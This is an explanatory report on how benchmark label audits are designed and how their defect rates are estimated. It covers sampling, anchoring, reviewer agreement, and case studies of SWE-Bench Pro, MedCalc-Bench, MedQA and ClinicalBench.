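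Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, illustrate how much the choice of tasks can affect an audit's error rate. They had two language models check all 500 tasks for tests that demand more than the task description states. Both models flagged 23% of the tasks overall, 85% of those that none of 30 leading systems had solved, and 5% of those that at least 90% of the systems had solved.

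OpenAI's later estimate that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro is broken refers to the whole benchmark, although the audit was again targeted. OpenAI first ran an automated filter over all 731 public tasks, and the 286 it flagged then went through two separate reviews. In one, AI agents investigated each task several times and a researcher made the final decision, classing 200 as broken. In the other, five engineers checked each task, and the count of broken tasks was 249. Broken tasks therefore made up 70% of the flagged tasks in one review and 87% in the other. As shares of all 731 tasks, the two counts are 27.4% and 34.1%, which OpenAI summarised as about 30%.

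This calculation counts all 445 unflagged tasks as sound. Reviewing a random 50 of them would have tested that assumption with little effort. If reviewers had found no defects in the 50, the upper limit on the defect rate among unflagged tasks would have been about 7%, or some 32 defective tasks missed.

### Showing or hiding the stored answer

Reviewers can either check the stored answer or work out their own without seeing it. Checking is faster, but seeing a plausible answer tends to pull a reviewer's judgement towards it, an effect psychologists call anchoring.

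In *Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations* (2016), Berzak, Huang and colleagues measured this effect with five trained students and 360 sentences by learners of English. For each sentence, one student annotated the grammar from scratch and a second reviewed the result. Two more students each reviewed the output of a different parser, a program that analyses grammar. Reviewers did not know where an annotation came from and had to approve or correct every word.

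The two parsers were almost equally accurate when measured against annotations made from scratch, at 82.3% and 82.1%. But each parser scored higher than the other when the reference was its own corrected output. The first led by 89.2% to 84.9%, and the second by 87.9% to 84.4%. The reviewers had evidently approved many analyses that they would not have produced themselves. Where the versions differed, a fifth student who did not know how each was made usually preferred the one made from scratch. Reviewers who can see an answer key will probably approve some wrong answers in the same way, which makes the reported defect rate too low.

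Auditors can also report false defects when they anchor on someone else's working. *PaperAnchor* (2026), which covers recomputing the numbers in AI-written papers, describes an early audit in which AI auditors could read the recipe behind each number. A blind re-audit rejected 17 of the 40 errors they reported. In about ten of those 17, the first auditor had followed a recipe that calculated a different quantity, for example by using the wrong baseline.

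Some studies have found little harm from visible labels. In *Analysis of Automatic Annotation Suggestions for Hard Discourse-Level Tasks in Expert Domains* (2019), annotators who saw a model's suggestions worked faster and, in one of two domains, agreed more, without noteworthy bias. In *Divide, Cache, Conquer* (2025), hiding a model's emotion labels from two annotators lowered agreement only slightly and increased annotation time by about 50%, so the researchers went back to showing them. Both studies are weak support for showing reviewers the answer key in an audit, because their labels required considerable interpretation and neither tested whether reviewers overlook a definite error in a label they can see.

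An audit can also use blind recomputation, in which a reviewer sees only the question and its context and writes an answer, which someone else then compares with the key. *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (Ye, Tawfik and colleagues, 2025) used this method for medical calculations and let physicians answer "N/A" if a score could not be computed. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026), a corrected edition of SWE-Bench Pro, used a similar check for programming tasks. Engineers who had seen neither the original task nor its solution wrote code from each revised description, and a revision was accepted only if that code passed the hidden tests.

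When a reviewer's answer differs from the key, the reviewer may be the one who is wrong. Suppose 5% of keys are wrong and a blind reviewer makes independent mistakes on 10% of items. The two will differ on about 14.5% of items, and the key will be wrong on only about a third of those. Someone therefore has to adjudicate the mismatches, preferably without knowing which answer is the key. Blind recomputation also tends to miss incomplete keys, because a reviewer who gives the listed answer has no reason to mention a second one that is equally good.

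Audits can also hide other information from reviewers. OpenAI's engineers saw the reference solution for each SWE-Bench Pro task but judged the task before reading the automated analysis. In *ClinicalBench* (2026), one physician scored answers without knowing which of two conditions had produced them. This keeps the physician from favouring one condition but doesn't prevent anchoring on the reference answer.

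### Several reviewers, one verdict

When several reviewers check each item, the rule for combining their verdicts can affect the estimated error rate more than the sample size does. Suppose 10% of items are defective, and each of three reviewers independently flags 80% of the defective items and 10% of the sound ones.

| An item counts as defective if | Real defects counted | Sound items counted | Reported defect rate |
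|---|---|---|---|
| any reviewer flags it | 99% | 27% | 34% |
| at least two flag it | 90% | 3% | 11% |
| all three flag it | 51% | 0.1% | 5% |

To produce SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI had three developers rate each of 1,699 randomly chosen tasks from the original SWE-bench for unclear descriptions and unfair tests, on a scale from 0 to 3 (*Introducing SWE-bench Verified*, 2024). The highest rating counted, so a serious complaint from one reviewer was enough to reject a task. This process rejected 68.3% of the tasks, and OpenAI acknowledged that it was probably overzealous. Strictness made sense for choosing which tasks to keep, since there were plenty, but it probably makes 68.3% too high an estimate of the original defect rate.

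Audits with two or more reviewers usually report how often the reviewers agreed. Raw agreement is misleading when defects are rare, because two reviewers who mark nearly every item as sound will agree on nearly all of them. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. In the following example, each reviewer flags 10 of 100 items.

| | Reviewer B: defective | Reviewer B: sound |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer A: defective | 5 | 5 |
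| Reviewer A: sound | 5 | 85 |

They agree on 90 items. If each had flagged 10% of items at random, they would have agreed on 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9, or 82%. Kappa is the agreement beyond chance, as a share of the most there could be:

κ = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. If each reviewer had flagged half the items, the same 90% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.80.

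Kappa depends on which items the reviewers judge. Aggarwal and Hu's two judges reached a kappa of 0.82, with 91% raw agreement, on a test set of clear cases, about half of them defective. On all of SWE-bench Verified, their kappa was 0.61.

Guo reports that two human relabelings of ImageNet's photographs found 11.1% and 15.7% of the original labels wrong, and agreed on 86% of the images. Those figures imply a kappa of only about 0.4, with roughly 6% of labels wrong according to both relabelings and 20% according to at least one.

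Reviewers can agree closely and still be wrong, because they can make the same mistake. When Aggarwal and Hu showed their judges the original fix for each task, agreement (kappa) rose from 0.78 to 0.87, but accuracy did not measurably improve. Ding and Wu ran the same language model twice on every CyberGym task, and the two runs agreed on 92.9% of the tasks. Two experts then independently examined each of the 107 disagreements, and a third settled the cases where they differed. In four cases, the final verdict matched neither run. Ding and Wu also re-examined a sample of the labels on which the runs agreed, because both runs could have made the same error.

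Adjudicators also make mistakes. *SynthAVE* (2026) describes a set of machine-made labels for shopping products. After an expert relabelled the 11.1% of labels marked by disagreement, the estimated error rate for the whole set fell from 9.5% to 2.1%. The 2.1% figure holds only if the expert was always right, which a single expert's labels cannot confirm. If the expert had been wrong on a tenth of the relabelled group, the overall rate would have been about 3.2%.

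Reviewers will be unable to judge some items, so they need an "undecidable" verdict. This verdict doesn't cover questions they find to have no answer, which count as defects. Three clinicians checked 100 random items from *ObGynLongBench* (2026), a set of 1,500 questions about pregnancy records, with the stored answers visible. They judged 96 answers correct, 1 wrong and 3 uncertain. The defect rate in the sample is therefore between 1% and 4%, depending on how many of the uncertain answers are wrong. Dropping those three from the count would hide that range.

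### What counts as a defect

An auditor may count only answers that are outright wrong, or may also count answers that are less than fully correct, such as an incomplete list or an answer that depends on an unstated assumption. About 30% of ImageNet photographs show several labelled objects, and Guo counts a photograph's label as correct if it names one of them. An auditor who treated all of those photographs as ambiguous would report a defect rate of about 41% instead of 11.1%.

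Several audits of SWE-Bench Pro have defined defects differently. Aggarwal and Hu's judges flagged 35% of its tasks for overly demanding tests alone, while OpenAI's figure for defects of every kind was 30%. Aggarwal and Hu used a low threshold, flagging a task if its tests would reject even one reasonable correct solution. Counting only tasks with the more serious of their two grades lowers their figure to 16%.

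Dan and colleagues flagged 53% of the same 731 tasks in an automated audit. After engineers revised those tasks, two further audits flagged 200 (27%), though the engineers rejected the flags on 45 of them. They eventually repaired or removed 480 tasks (66%). But in 223 of these, the only task-specific change was to the grading files, and a few other edits fixed no defect. The categories concerning instructions and test coverage contain 212 tasks (29%), which is close to OpenAI's estimate.

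Anyone who wants to correct a score needs separate figures for wrong and incomplete answers, because the two distort it differently. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, argues that every leaderboard should publish an audit trail, including the hidden requirements in its tests and a second score on any cleaner subset. For a defect rate to be usable, the audit report must state:

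- how the auditors chose the items, how many they checked and how many were defective, with the size of each category if they sampled by category
- what the reviewers could see before they gave a verdict
- how many reviewers judged each item, how often they agreed before any discussion, and who settled the disagreements by what rule
- what counted as a defect, with wrong, incomplete and undecidable items listed separately

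## Physician audits of medical exam and calculation benchmarks

The questions and answers in MedQA, a widely used multiple-choice medical benchmark, come from websites that prepare students for the US medical licensing exam. Language models and scripts worked out the answers in MedCalc-Bench, another widely used medical benchmark. Auditors estimate that about 27% of MedCalc-Bench's test items have unreliable answers. For MedQA, one audit points to about 7% of questions and another to 2%. Some of the gap between the benchmarks reflects a real difference in quality, and some comes from the auditors' methods.

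### How MedCalc-Bench got its answers

MedCalc-Bench tests whether a model can read a patient's notes and compute a score that doctors use to judge risk or plan treatment. The LACE score, for example, estimates the risk that a patient will soon return to hospital. A patient who stayed four days (4 points) after an emergency admission (3 points), with a comorbidity index of 2 (2 points) and two recent emergency visits (2 points), scores 11.

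The benchmark covers 55 such calculators, with 10,053 training items and 1,047 test items. The notes come from published case reports. GPT-3.5 matched each note to a suitable calculator, GPT-4 extracted the values the calculator needs, and a Python script computed the label from those values. A model's answer counts as correct if it is within 5% of the label or, for a date, matches it exactly.

Besides the risks of misread values and script bugs, GPT-3.5 may pick a calculator that doesn't suit the patient. Case reports also leave out many routine measurements, but this process always produced a number, even when the notes lacked a value the calculator requires.

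### Two automated checks and a physician check

Ye and colleagues audited the original 2024 release in three phases. In the first, Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model with access to web search, received each test item with its label, the values GPT-4 had extracted and an explanation of the calculation. They ran the model five times on each item and flagged the label if the model found a clinically meaningful error in at least four runs. They flagged 279 labels (26.6%) across 40 of the 55 calculators.

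A physician on the team then reviewed seven flagged items and agreed with the model on all seven. This is weak support because the physician chose the items and read the model's criticism of each label before judging it. Even without those problems, the lower bound of the Wilson interval for seven out of seven is 65%.

In the second phase, Gemini 2.5 Pro received only the notes and the question. It could search the web, run code, and answer "unknown". Ye and colleagues accepted a new label if four of five runs agreed, or if three agreed and a fourth came close. This produced new labels for 887 of the 1,047 items. The new label differed from the original by more than 5% on 220 items and was "unknown" on another 66. Together these make up 27.3% of the test set. Ye and colleagues describe this as a minimum, because it counts the 160 items without a new label as sound. If all 160 were defective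 too, the rate would be 42.6%.

In the third phase, three physicians computed the answers to 50 of the 286 disputed items without seeing either label. Their answers agreed with the new label on 37 items (74%) and with the original on 10 (20%).

### A haemoglobin value recorded as albumin

In one flagged item, the task is to calculate a patient's albumin-corrected anion gap. Doctors calculate the anion gap, a sign of excess acid in the blood, by subtracting chloride and bicarbonate from sodium. Low levels of albumin, a blood protein, make the gap look smaller than it should, so the correction adds 2.5 for every g/dL of albumin below 4.

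The patient is a 58-year-old man with diabetes and severely acidic blood. His sodium is 136, his chloride 101 and his bicarbonate 5, so his uncorrected gap is 136 − 101 − 5 = 30, which is very high. The notes don't give his albumin. GPT-4 recorded it as 17.1 g/dL, a physiologically impossible value that is in fact his haemoglobin. The script then computed

30 + 2.5 × (4 − 17.1) = −2.75

and stored −2.75 as the correct answer. A careful model will reply that the notes lack the albumin value, and the scorer will mark it wrong. A model that assumes normal albumin and answers 30 also gets no credit. To earn the mark, a model has to confuse the same two values as GPT-4.

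Ye and colleagues found two other recurring kinds of error. In one example, the script for the Glasgow Coma Scale, which measures how conscious a patient is, counted a value twice. In another, the task was to correct a patient's sodium level for high blood sugar, but her blood sugar was dangerously low, so the correction made no clinical sense.

### When several answers are defensible

Some disputed items have no single correct answer. One of two recurring reasons in the physicians' comments is that many notes follow a patient over weeks or months, but the question doesn't specify whether to compute the score at admission, at the worst point of the illness or at discharge. The score can change a lot in that time as the patient's condition changes.

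Second, the rules for medical calculations change. To compare opioid doses, doctors convert them to an equivalent dose of morphine. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) used to multiply methadone doses above 60 mg a day by 12. It now multiplies them by 4.7 and warns that the conversion is unreliable at high doses. A methadone dose of 80 mg a day is therefore equivalent to 960 mg of morphine under the old rule and 376 mg under the new one. Some US states still publish the old figures, so either answer is defensible, but the scorer accepts only one.

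Recomputing the label doesn't fix such an item, because the new number comes from just another defensible reading of the question. The question itself needs to include a date or name a guideline.

### How firm the 27% estimate is

The physicians' answers are good evidence that the new labels are better than the originals on disputed items, but weaker evidence about the size of the problem. Ye and colleagues chose the 50 items because the two labels disagreed strongly, so the sample contains no information about the 601 items on which the labels agreed or the 160 without a new label.

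The sample also casts doubt on 27.3% as a minimum. If the 50 items are typical of all 286, the original label is right on about a fifth of them, which leaves about 229 defective labels, or 22% of the test set (18% to 24%, based on the confidence interval for that fifth). The share could be a little higher, because the comparison with physicians was more lenient than the benchmark's own scoring. For whole-number scores below 20, it allowed a difference of one point, so an original label of 4 counted as agreeing with a physician's 5. The share could also be lower, because the labels may be right more often on items with milder disagreements than on these 50.

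Only one physician computed each answer, and physicians make mistakes. All three were also authors of the paper, but they didn't see the new labels, so they could hardly have favoured them. A bigger problem is that both automated phases used Gemini, so the votes can't catch a scoring rule that it consistently misreads. Ye and colleagues acknowledge this, but they also treat the similar results of the two phases (26.6% and 27.3%) as a sanity check. This is weak support because both totals come from one model, and they may not consist of the same items.

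Ye and colleagues' estimate of the size of the label errors also has a gap. On the physician-labelled items, the average relative error was 72.7% for the original labels and 20.1% for the new ones. To extend this to the whole test set, they assumed that, on the 761 unflagged items, the original labels were perfect and the new labels were within about 5% of them. This gave an average error of 19.8% for the original labels and at most 9.3% for the new ones. But the second assumption can't apply to 160 of the 761 items, because they have no new label.

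Another team's clinician review, which Ye and colleagues cite, recommended removing only 10.3% of the test items and accepted the rest.

### The effect on measured accuracy

Ye and colleagues graded four frontier models on the 887 relabeled items, using the physicians' answers where available. The same outputs scored between 62.5% and 69.4% against the original labels, 16 to 23 points lower than against the new ones.

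Nearly all of that difference must come from the 286 disputed items, which are 32% of the 887. On those items, the models must have matched the new label roughly 50 to 70 percentage points more often than the original. This supports the new labels, although models using the same websites and tools as Gemini may share its mistakes. The scores under the new labels are probably too high for the full test set, because they leave out the 160 items on which Gemini couldn't reach a stable answer.

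The change varied by about seven points across the four models, as much as the gap between the best and worst under the original labels. The choice of labels could therefore change their ranking.

A later release of the benchmark changed scores by a similar amount. When Anthropic launched Claude for Healthcare in January 2026, it reported MedCalc-Bench scores of 47.9% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 54.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, but did not name the benchmark version. Ye and colleagues tried to reproduce these scores on two versions.

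| | Haiku 4.5 | Sonnet 4.5 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported by Anthropic | 47.9% | 54.4% | 6.5 points |
| Reproduction, original release | 50.7% | 62.6% | 11.9 points |
| Reproduction, version 1.2 | 65.3% | 80.5% | 15.2 points |

They conclude that Anthropic probably used the original release. But the table doesn't isolate the effect of better labels, because version 1.2 replaced about 70% of the test items and annotations.

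### Training on the labels

Developers also use benchmark labels to train models. Ye and colleagues trained two copies of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on the same 4,593 items, one with the original labels and one with the new ones. They used reinforcement learning, which rewards answers that match the label. Both copies began at 28% accuracy on the 50 physician-labelled items. Late in training, the copy with the new labels averaged 51.9% and the copy with the original labels averaged 38.4%.

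The reported margins of error, about 1.5 points, reflect variation between training checkpoints. Treating the 50 items as a random sample would instead give each score a margin of about 14 points.

On all 887 items, graded against the new labels, the copy trained on those labels scored 71.4% and the copy trained on the original labels scored 62.6%. Up to 7.4 points of that 8.8-point gap could come from learning when to answer "unknown", which is correct for 7.4% of the items under the new labels but never earns a reward under the original labels. On MedQA and two later versions of MedCalc-Bench, the copy trained on the new labels was only about one point ahead.

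### Bugs in the calculators

Krohn-Grimberghe (2026), in *MedCalc-Bench Doesn't Measure What You Think*, checked the code of all 55 calculators against clinical sources, with help from several language models. This software review, by one researcher without a physician panel, found more than 20 errors. Some were corrected by switching to another version of a formula, such as replacing an older liver score with its successor. Others were bugs. The script for the Charlson Comorbidity Index contained "liver_diease" instead of "liver_disease", so every patient with liver disease lost the points for it.

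Bugs of this kind can also distort a comparison between conditions. Krohn-Grimberghe tested GLM-4.6V, a mid-range model, on the 1,100 test items of a later release, with and without the calculator's specification in the prompt. Accuracy was 81.5% with the specification and 51.9% without it, and Krohn-Grimberghe attributes the gain to the model no longer having to recall formulas. But the specification was the benchmark's own code, so where a bug in that code also produced the label, a model that follows the code gets credit for the wrong answer and one that uses the correct formula is marked wrong. Krohn-Grimberghe graded against corrected calculators where applicable, which reduces the advantage of following faulty code.

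A stronger model, GPT-5.2-Thinking, then tried the 198 items that GLM-4.6V had still failed with the specification and some extra guidance, and solved 140. Krohn-Grimberghe judged that 19 of the remaining 58 had faulty labels or scoring, 10 were ambiguous and 29 were probably the model's own errors. The 19 faulty items are 1.7% of the test set, far below 27%, but the release was newer and the search covered only items that both models had failed.

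### The 2024 relabelling of MedQA

MedQA's test set has 1,273 multiple-choice questions. For *Capabilities of Gemini Models in Medicine*, the 2024 paper that introduced Google's Med-Gemini models, 18 US primary care physicians relabeled the whole set, with at least three physicians per question. Each physician first answered the question without seeing the answer key, choosing more than one option if necessary, and reported any missing information. The physician then saw the key and could change the answer.

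To combine the ratings, the researchers repeatedly drew committees of three from each question's raters and required a unanimous vote. On average, 3.8% of questions lacked information such as a figure or a laboratory result, 2.9% probably had a wrong key, and 0.7% had more than one good answer, for a total of about 7%, or some 94 questions. The total depends heavily on the voting rule, as the researchers discarded as many as 20.9% of the questions with a majority vote.

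After the physicians saw the key, the average overlap between the options different physicians chose rose from about 50% to about 75%. Some will have recognised their own mistakes, and others may have deferred to the key. The low initial agreement shows how noisy blind answers can be when general practitioners answer questions from many specialties, mostly without looking anything up. Calculating a score from a patient's notes is a different task, but the low agreement is still a reason for caution about the 50 MedCalc-Bench items, each of which only one physician answered.

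Removing the questions with missing information or wrong keys raised the accuracy of Med-Gemini's largest text model only from 91.1% to 91.8%. These accuracies imply that the model matched the key on about four-fifths of the removed questions. Perhaps the physicians were wrong about some of the keys, or the missing figure wasn't needed. The model had also trained on some 10,000 other MedQA questions and may have learned how their writers think.

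### Tracing o1's errors to their sources

*Benchmark Integrity and Reasoning-Trace Errors in Medical Question Answering* (Liu, Liu and Wright, 2026) examined the 63 of 1,273 MedQA questions that OpenAI's o1 answered incorrectly according to the key, which put the model's accuracy at 95%. The researchers found the original of each of the 63 questions on Medbullets, AMBOSS or Lecturio, three exam-preparation platforms that still maintain their questions, and compared it with MedQA's copy.

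Fourteen of the 63 questions (22%) had lost a figure needed to answer them. One describes a woman with burning pain behind the breastbone and asks for its cause. The original included a chest scan showing scarring in her lungs, which points to a disease that also affects the oesophagus. MedQA's version doesn't mention a scan, so a reader can't tell that anything is missing.

The platforms had since corrected ambiguities in another 12 questions (19%). One question asks about a three-month-old with a heart murmur, and the answer key gives a chromosome deletion as the cause. In MedQA's version, fetal alcohol exposure is also a plausible cause. The platform later added that the infant's muscles cramp when a doctor takes the blood pressure, a sign of low calcium that points to the deletion. MedQA is a fixed copy, so it never received the correction.

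In total, 26 of the 63 apparent errors (41%) involved a defective question. Neither o1 nor the smaller o3-mini pointed out a problem in any of the 26, while the newer GPT-5.2 did so in six. A physician who reviewed samples from MedQA and three other medical benchmarks for *Medmarks* (Warner, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) also found questions with missing images, summaries or units. On open-ended questions, Warner and colleagues noticed that some newer judge models have enough medical knowledge to correct a poor reference answer. They call this both a benefit and an issue, since the judge is then no longer just comparing the output with the reference.

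The 26 questions are only 2% of the whole test set, but this is a minimum because nobody traced the 1,210 questions on which o1 matched the key. If o1 matches the key on defective questions as often as Med-Gemini seems to, a search of o1's errors would find only about a fifth of the defective questions.

Liu and colleagues call the remaining 37 errors confirmed model failures, but some of those answer keys may also be wrong, even if the platform has never corrected them. They gave the 37 questions to three other models, which scored between 38% and 49%. Those scores can't be compared with o1's, because the set contains only questions that o1 failed. Removing only the 26 defective questions that o1 failed would bias comparisons in a similar way. It would raise o1's accuracy from 95% to 97%, but it might raise another model's accuracy less if that model failed different defective questions.

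Liu and colleagues kept the 26 questions in a later experiment, on the grounds that "these items affect all steering conditions equally". In that experiment, they adjusted the internal activations of a small model, and its MedQA accuracy rose from 56.8% to 59.7%. Using the same answer key for every condition doesn't guarantee that defects affect them all equally. The 2.9-point gain is larger than the 2% of questions they knew to be defective, so those questions alone can't have produced it. But if the defect rate is the 7% from the 2024 relabelling, defects could account for the whole gain.

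Physicians from another country may disagree with an answer key that is right for US practice. *FindTheFlaws* (2025) describes a review of 319 MedQA questions, chosen so that a version of GPT-4 was wrong on 80% of them according to the key. One of two groups of clinicians still agreed with the model on about 54%. Where clinicians disagreed with the key, the researchers could not tell whether the key was wrong, the clinicians were wrong, or UK-trained clinicians had applied standards that differ from US ones.

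### Why the rates differ

The table compares the main audits with the clinician check of *ObGynLongBench*, the set of questions about pregnancy records.

| Audit | Items checked | Standard for a defect | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedCalc-Bench, Ye and colleagues | All 1,047 test items | Recomputation by a model, with a physician check of 50 disputed items | 27.3% |
| MedQA, *Capabilities of Gemini Models in Medicine* | All 1,273 test questions | Unanimous vote of three physicians | About 7% |
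| MedQA, Liu and colleagues | The 63 questions that o1 failed | Missing figure or later correction at the source | 41% of the 63, or 2% of the test set |
| *ObGynLongBench* | 100 random items | Majority of three physicians who saw the key | 1% wrong, 3% uncertain |

MedCalc-Bench and MedQA probably differ in large part because their references were made differently. MedQA's questions came from exam platforms, which have staff who write and correct questions and thousands of students who complain about bad ones. The GPT-4 output and scripts behind MedCalc-Bench's references had no comparable review. Many of MedQA's defects came from copying the text of the questions without the figures.

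The rate of disagreement also depends on the answer format. Two physicians who would treat a patient slightly differently may still choose the same option out of four. But if they calculate a score using laboratory values from different days, their results can easily differ by more than 5%, which an auditor will count as a disagreement. Some of the 27% therefore comes from questions that are too vague for a numerical answer.

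The voting rules widen the gap between the rates. A MedQA key counts as wrong only if all three physicians reject it. The 27.3% rate for MedCalc-Bench did not require any physician's agreement, and physicians who later checked 50 of the disputed items agreed with the original label on a fifth of them.

The *ObGynLongBench* error rate is low partly because its reviewers, three resident doctors who had no part in building the benchmark, saw the stored answer from the start. All three agreed on 90% of the items. They found one wrong answer in 100, from which the researchers estimate that fewer than 5% of answers are clearly wrong. The Wilson interval is 0.2% to 5.4%, or 1.6% to 9.8% if the three uncertain answers are also wrong. Even 9.8% is far below the share of flawed answers in *ClinicalBench*, where a physician rated only 44% of the reference answers fully correct.

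## A physician audit by question type, with two conditions compared

ClinicalBench is a set of 400 questions about 43 hospital patients. Alex Stinard, an emergency physician, published it in 2026 to test EpiKG, a system that retrieves facts from a patient's records and gives them to a language model. Stinard reports the rate of defective reference answers for each question type and compares two conditions on the same questions. Physicians also judged the model's answers directly, so readers can check whether the defective references changed the comparison's result.

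### The references and the two conditions

The records come from MIMIC-IV, a collection of de-identified notes from a Boston hospital. The questions fall into nine categories, most of which test something that is easy to misread in medical notes. A negation question, for example, depends on noticing that the notes rule out a condition. A family history question depends on noticing that a relative, rather than the patient, had a disease. A change question compares the patient's drugs at two admissions.

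A language-processing pipeline found conditions and drugs in the notes and labelled each mention as present, absent, possible, conditional, hypothetical, historical or family history. A language model then wrote the first set of reference answers, which no physician checked. After a pilot review of 30 items, Stinard corrected 54 references and used the corrected set for all reported scores.

The labels come from 122 trigger phrases, which extend an older method called ConText. *ContextD*, which adapts ConText to Dutch medical records, explains that the method treats a condition as recent, not negated and belonging to the patient unless a trigger phrase in the same sentence overrides one of those defaults. In "no signs of viral infection", the trigger "no signs of" applies to everything up to the end of the sentence, so the infection counts as negated.

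The audit compared two conditions, both using Claude Opus 4.6. In the first, the model answered without retrieving anything from the records. In the second, the routed system, EpiKG selected facts from a graph of the labelled mentions by a method that depended on the type of question:

- For a change question, it grouped the facts by admission and listed those that appeared in only one admission or in both.
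- For a current-state question, it kept the facts labelled current.
- For a historical question, it kept the facts labelled past, and marked as "resolved" anything that appeared in earlier admissions but not in the latest one.
- For the other types, it ran a general search of the graph.

The model received these facts together with passages from the notes. In the main results, the routed system took each question's type from the benchmark's own data, so it did not have to work it out.

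### Defect rates by question type

Stinard rated both conditions' answers to 120 questions without being told which condition produced each answer. One repeated review brought the total to 241 records, each with a rating of the reference answer. The reference was not fully correct in 56% of the records, including 29.5% where it was outright wrong and 19.5% where it needed revision.

| Category | Questions in the benchmark | Questions audited | References not fully correct |
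|---|---|---|---|
| Change | 30 | 15 | 100% |
| Historical | 50 | 15 | 63.3% |
| Uncertainty | 40 | 20 | 60.0% |
| Current state | 50 | 15 | 56.7% |
| Negation | 110 | 5 | 50.0% |
| Sequence | 40 | 20 | 50.0% |
| Conditional | 20 | 10 | 45.0% |
| Duration | 30 | 10 | 35.0% |
| Family history | 30 | 10 | 30.0% |
| All | 400 | 120 | 56.0% |

The difference between the change and family history categories is far too large to be due to chance. Most of the other categories could easily rank differently in a larger audit.

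Negation is the largest category, but only five of its 110 questions were in the audit. Weighting each category by its size gives an overall defect rate of 54%, close to the reported 56%. However, a sample of five is consistent with a true defect rate for negation anywhere from 17% to 83%, and that uncertainty alone would put the overall rate between 45% and 63%.

The audited questions don't look like a random sample within each category either. In eight of the nine categories, the routed system had passed the benchmark's keyword scorer on exactly half of the audited questions, rounded down. In the full benchmark, its pass rate in those categories ranged from 45% to 82%. The most likely explanation is that Stinard chose equal numbers of passes and failures. If so, failures are over-represented, and because a wrong reference can cause a failure, the 56% figure may be somewhat too high.

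Stinard rated each reference twice, once beside each condition's answer, and the two ratings did not always match. In the historical category, 11 of the 30 ratings were "fully correct". Because 11 is odd, at least one of the 15 references must have received two different ratings. The same reasoning applies to four other categories. Stinard later made a single decision on each of the 120 questions. Of these, 45 could stay as they were, 55 needed a new reference and 20 needed to be replaced with new questions, so 62.5% were defective by that count.

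Two outside physicians, one senior and one a resident, then reviewed the answers to 50 questions under both conditions and found 61% to 64% of the references defective. But Stinard also reports that the resident rated only 31 of 100 references fully correct, which would make the resident's rate 69%. Stinard gives a kappa of 0.615 for the reviewers' ratings of the references, but says elsewhere that nobody formally measured agreement. Still, all three physicians found more than half of the references defective, and the outside reviewers were stricter than Stinard.

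### Why so many references were wrong

Stinard identified 78 problem questions and attributed 28 of them, the largest group, to the program that labels mentions. Its most typical mistake was misreading the phrase "history of", which doctors normally use for a chronic condition that the patient still has. The pipeline turned a note of a "history of heart failure" into a reference answer stating that the heart failure had resolved.

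But the phrase is not always used that way. *Objectify, Don't Delete* (2026), a paper on AI-written notes of medical consultations, lists defects that clinicians complain about. One is that the software rewrites active diagnoses as "History of X", which suggests that these clinicians take the phrase to mean the problem is over. Heart failure usually persists, while pneumonia usually resolves, so any rule that gives "history of" a single meaning will be wrong for some conditions.

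The program's labels were fairly accurate. Stinard compared them with a physician's on 189 mentions and found 89.4% agreement, including on all 28 mentions that the physician called historical. The benchmark defines "historical" as previously true and not necessarily current, which fairly describes heart failure in a patient's history. The mistake seems to have come later, when the software turned "historical" into "resolved", so a test of the labels alone would not detect it.

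The program also confused uncertainty about a finding's cause with uncertainty about the finding itself. A note read "edema, likely due to noncompliance", meaning that the patient's swelling probably came from not following treatment, but the reference described the swelling as uncertain.

Another 16 references stated the opposite of the record, such as one that reported no swelling when the examination had found it on both sides. In 11, the pipeline recorded ordinary text as a medical finding. For example, it extracted a fever from the discharge instruction "call if fever >101" and recorded a urinary catheter as a diagnosis. Eight gave an order of events that the notes didn't support.

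The remaining common fault, mixed-up drug lists, affected ten questions. According to Stinard, every reference answer to a change question combined drugs ordered during a hospital stay, such as heparin and intravenous antibiotics, with those prescribed at discharge. A drug given only on the ward could then look like a regular medicine that a doctor had stopped.

Some automatically written references are better than these. Cahoon, Stanwyck and colleagues (2026), in *A Living Benchmark for Information Retrieval from Electronic Health Records*, used language models to extract facts from patients' notes at Stanford and to write questions and answers from them. Two physicians reviewed each of the 675 pairs. They judged 92.0% of the answers consistent with the record, 89.8% complete and 94.2% relevant. Between 10% and 24% of the answers failed at least one of these criteria, depending on how much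 the failures overlap.

Cahoon and colleagues did not use a fixed list of trigger phrases, which may explain part of the difference. Their questions also differed. ClinicalBench concentrates on negation, timing and family history, the same distinctions that its labelling program had to make correctly.

### The largest gain came from the worst category

Across all 400 questions, the keyword scorer scored the model alone at 21.8% and the routed system at 68.5%. The gain was largest on change questions, where the score rose from 10.0% to 96.7% although none of the audited reference answers was correct.

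Readers can compare the keyword scores on the audited questions with Stinard's judgement of the same answers. The physician columns count only fully correct answers.

| Category | Keyword, model alone | Keyword, routed | Physician, model alone | Physician, routed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change | 0% | 100% | 6.7% | 0% |
| Historical | 6.7% | 46.7% | 40.0% | 86.7% |
| Uncertainty | 5.0% | 50.0% | 25.0% | 75.0% |
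| Current state | 20.0% | 46.7% | 33.3% | 66.7% |
| Negation | 40.0% | 40.0% | 0% | 60.0% |
| Sequence | 10.0% | 50.0% | 10.0% | 55.0% |
| Conditional | 0% | 50.0% | 60.0% | 80.0% |
| Duration | 40.0% | 50.0% | 30.0% | 70.0% |
| Family history | 0% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 80.0% |
| All | 10.8% | 55.0% | 27.5% | 62.5% |

The keyword scorer passed all 15 of the routed system's answers to change questions, but Stinard rated none of them fully correct. The model alone had one fully correct answer. The routed system had seven answers that were at least partly correct, compared with three for the model alone. Retrieval may have helped a little, but the physician's ratings show nothing close to a gain of 87 points.

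The routed system's format probably explains much of the keyword result. The scorer requires a change answer to contain a word such as "added" or "removed", and the system's method for change questions produces lists under such headings. The scorer also checks for drug names, but not whether the comparison is right. When the system had to infer the question type from the wording, it identified only half of the change questions, and its score in that category fell from 96.7% to 30.0%.

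These 15 questions reverse the direction of the keyword scorer's error. Across all 120 audited questions, the scorer shows a gain of 44.2 points and the physician's ratings show 35.0, so the scorer overstates the benefit. Without the change questions, the gains are 36.2 and 41.0 points, and the scorer understates it.

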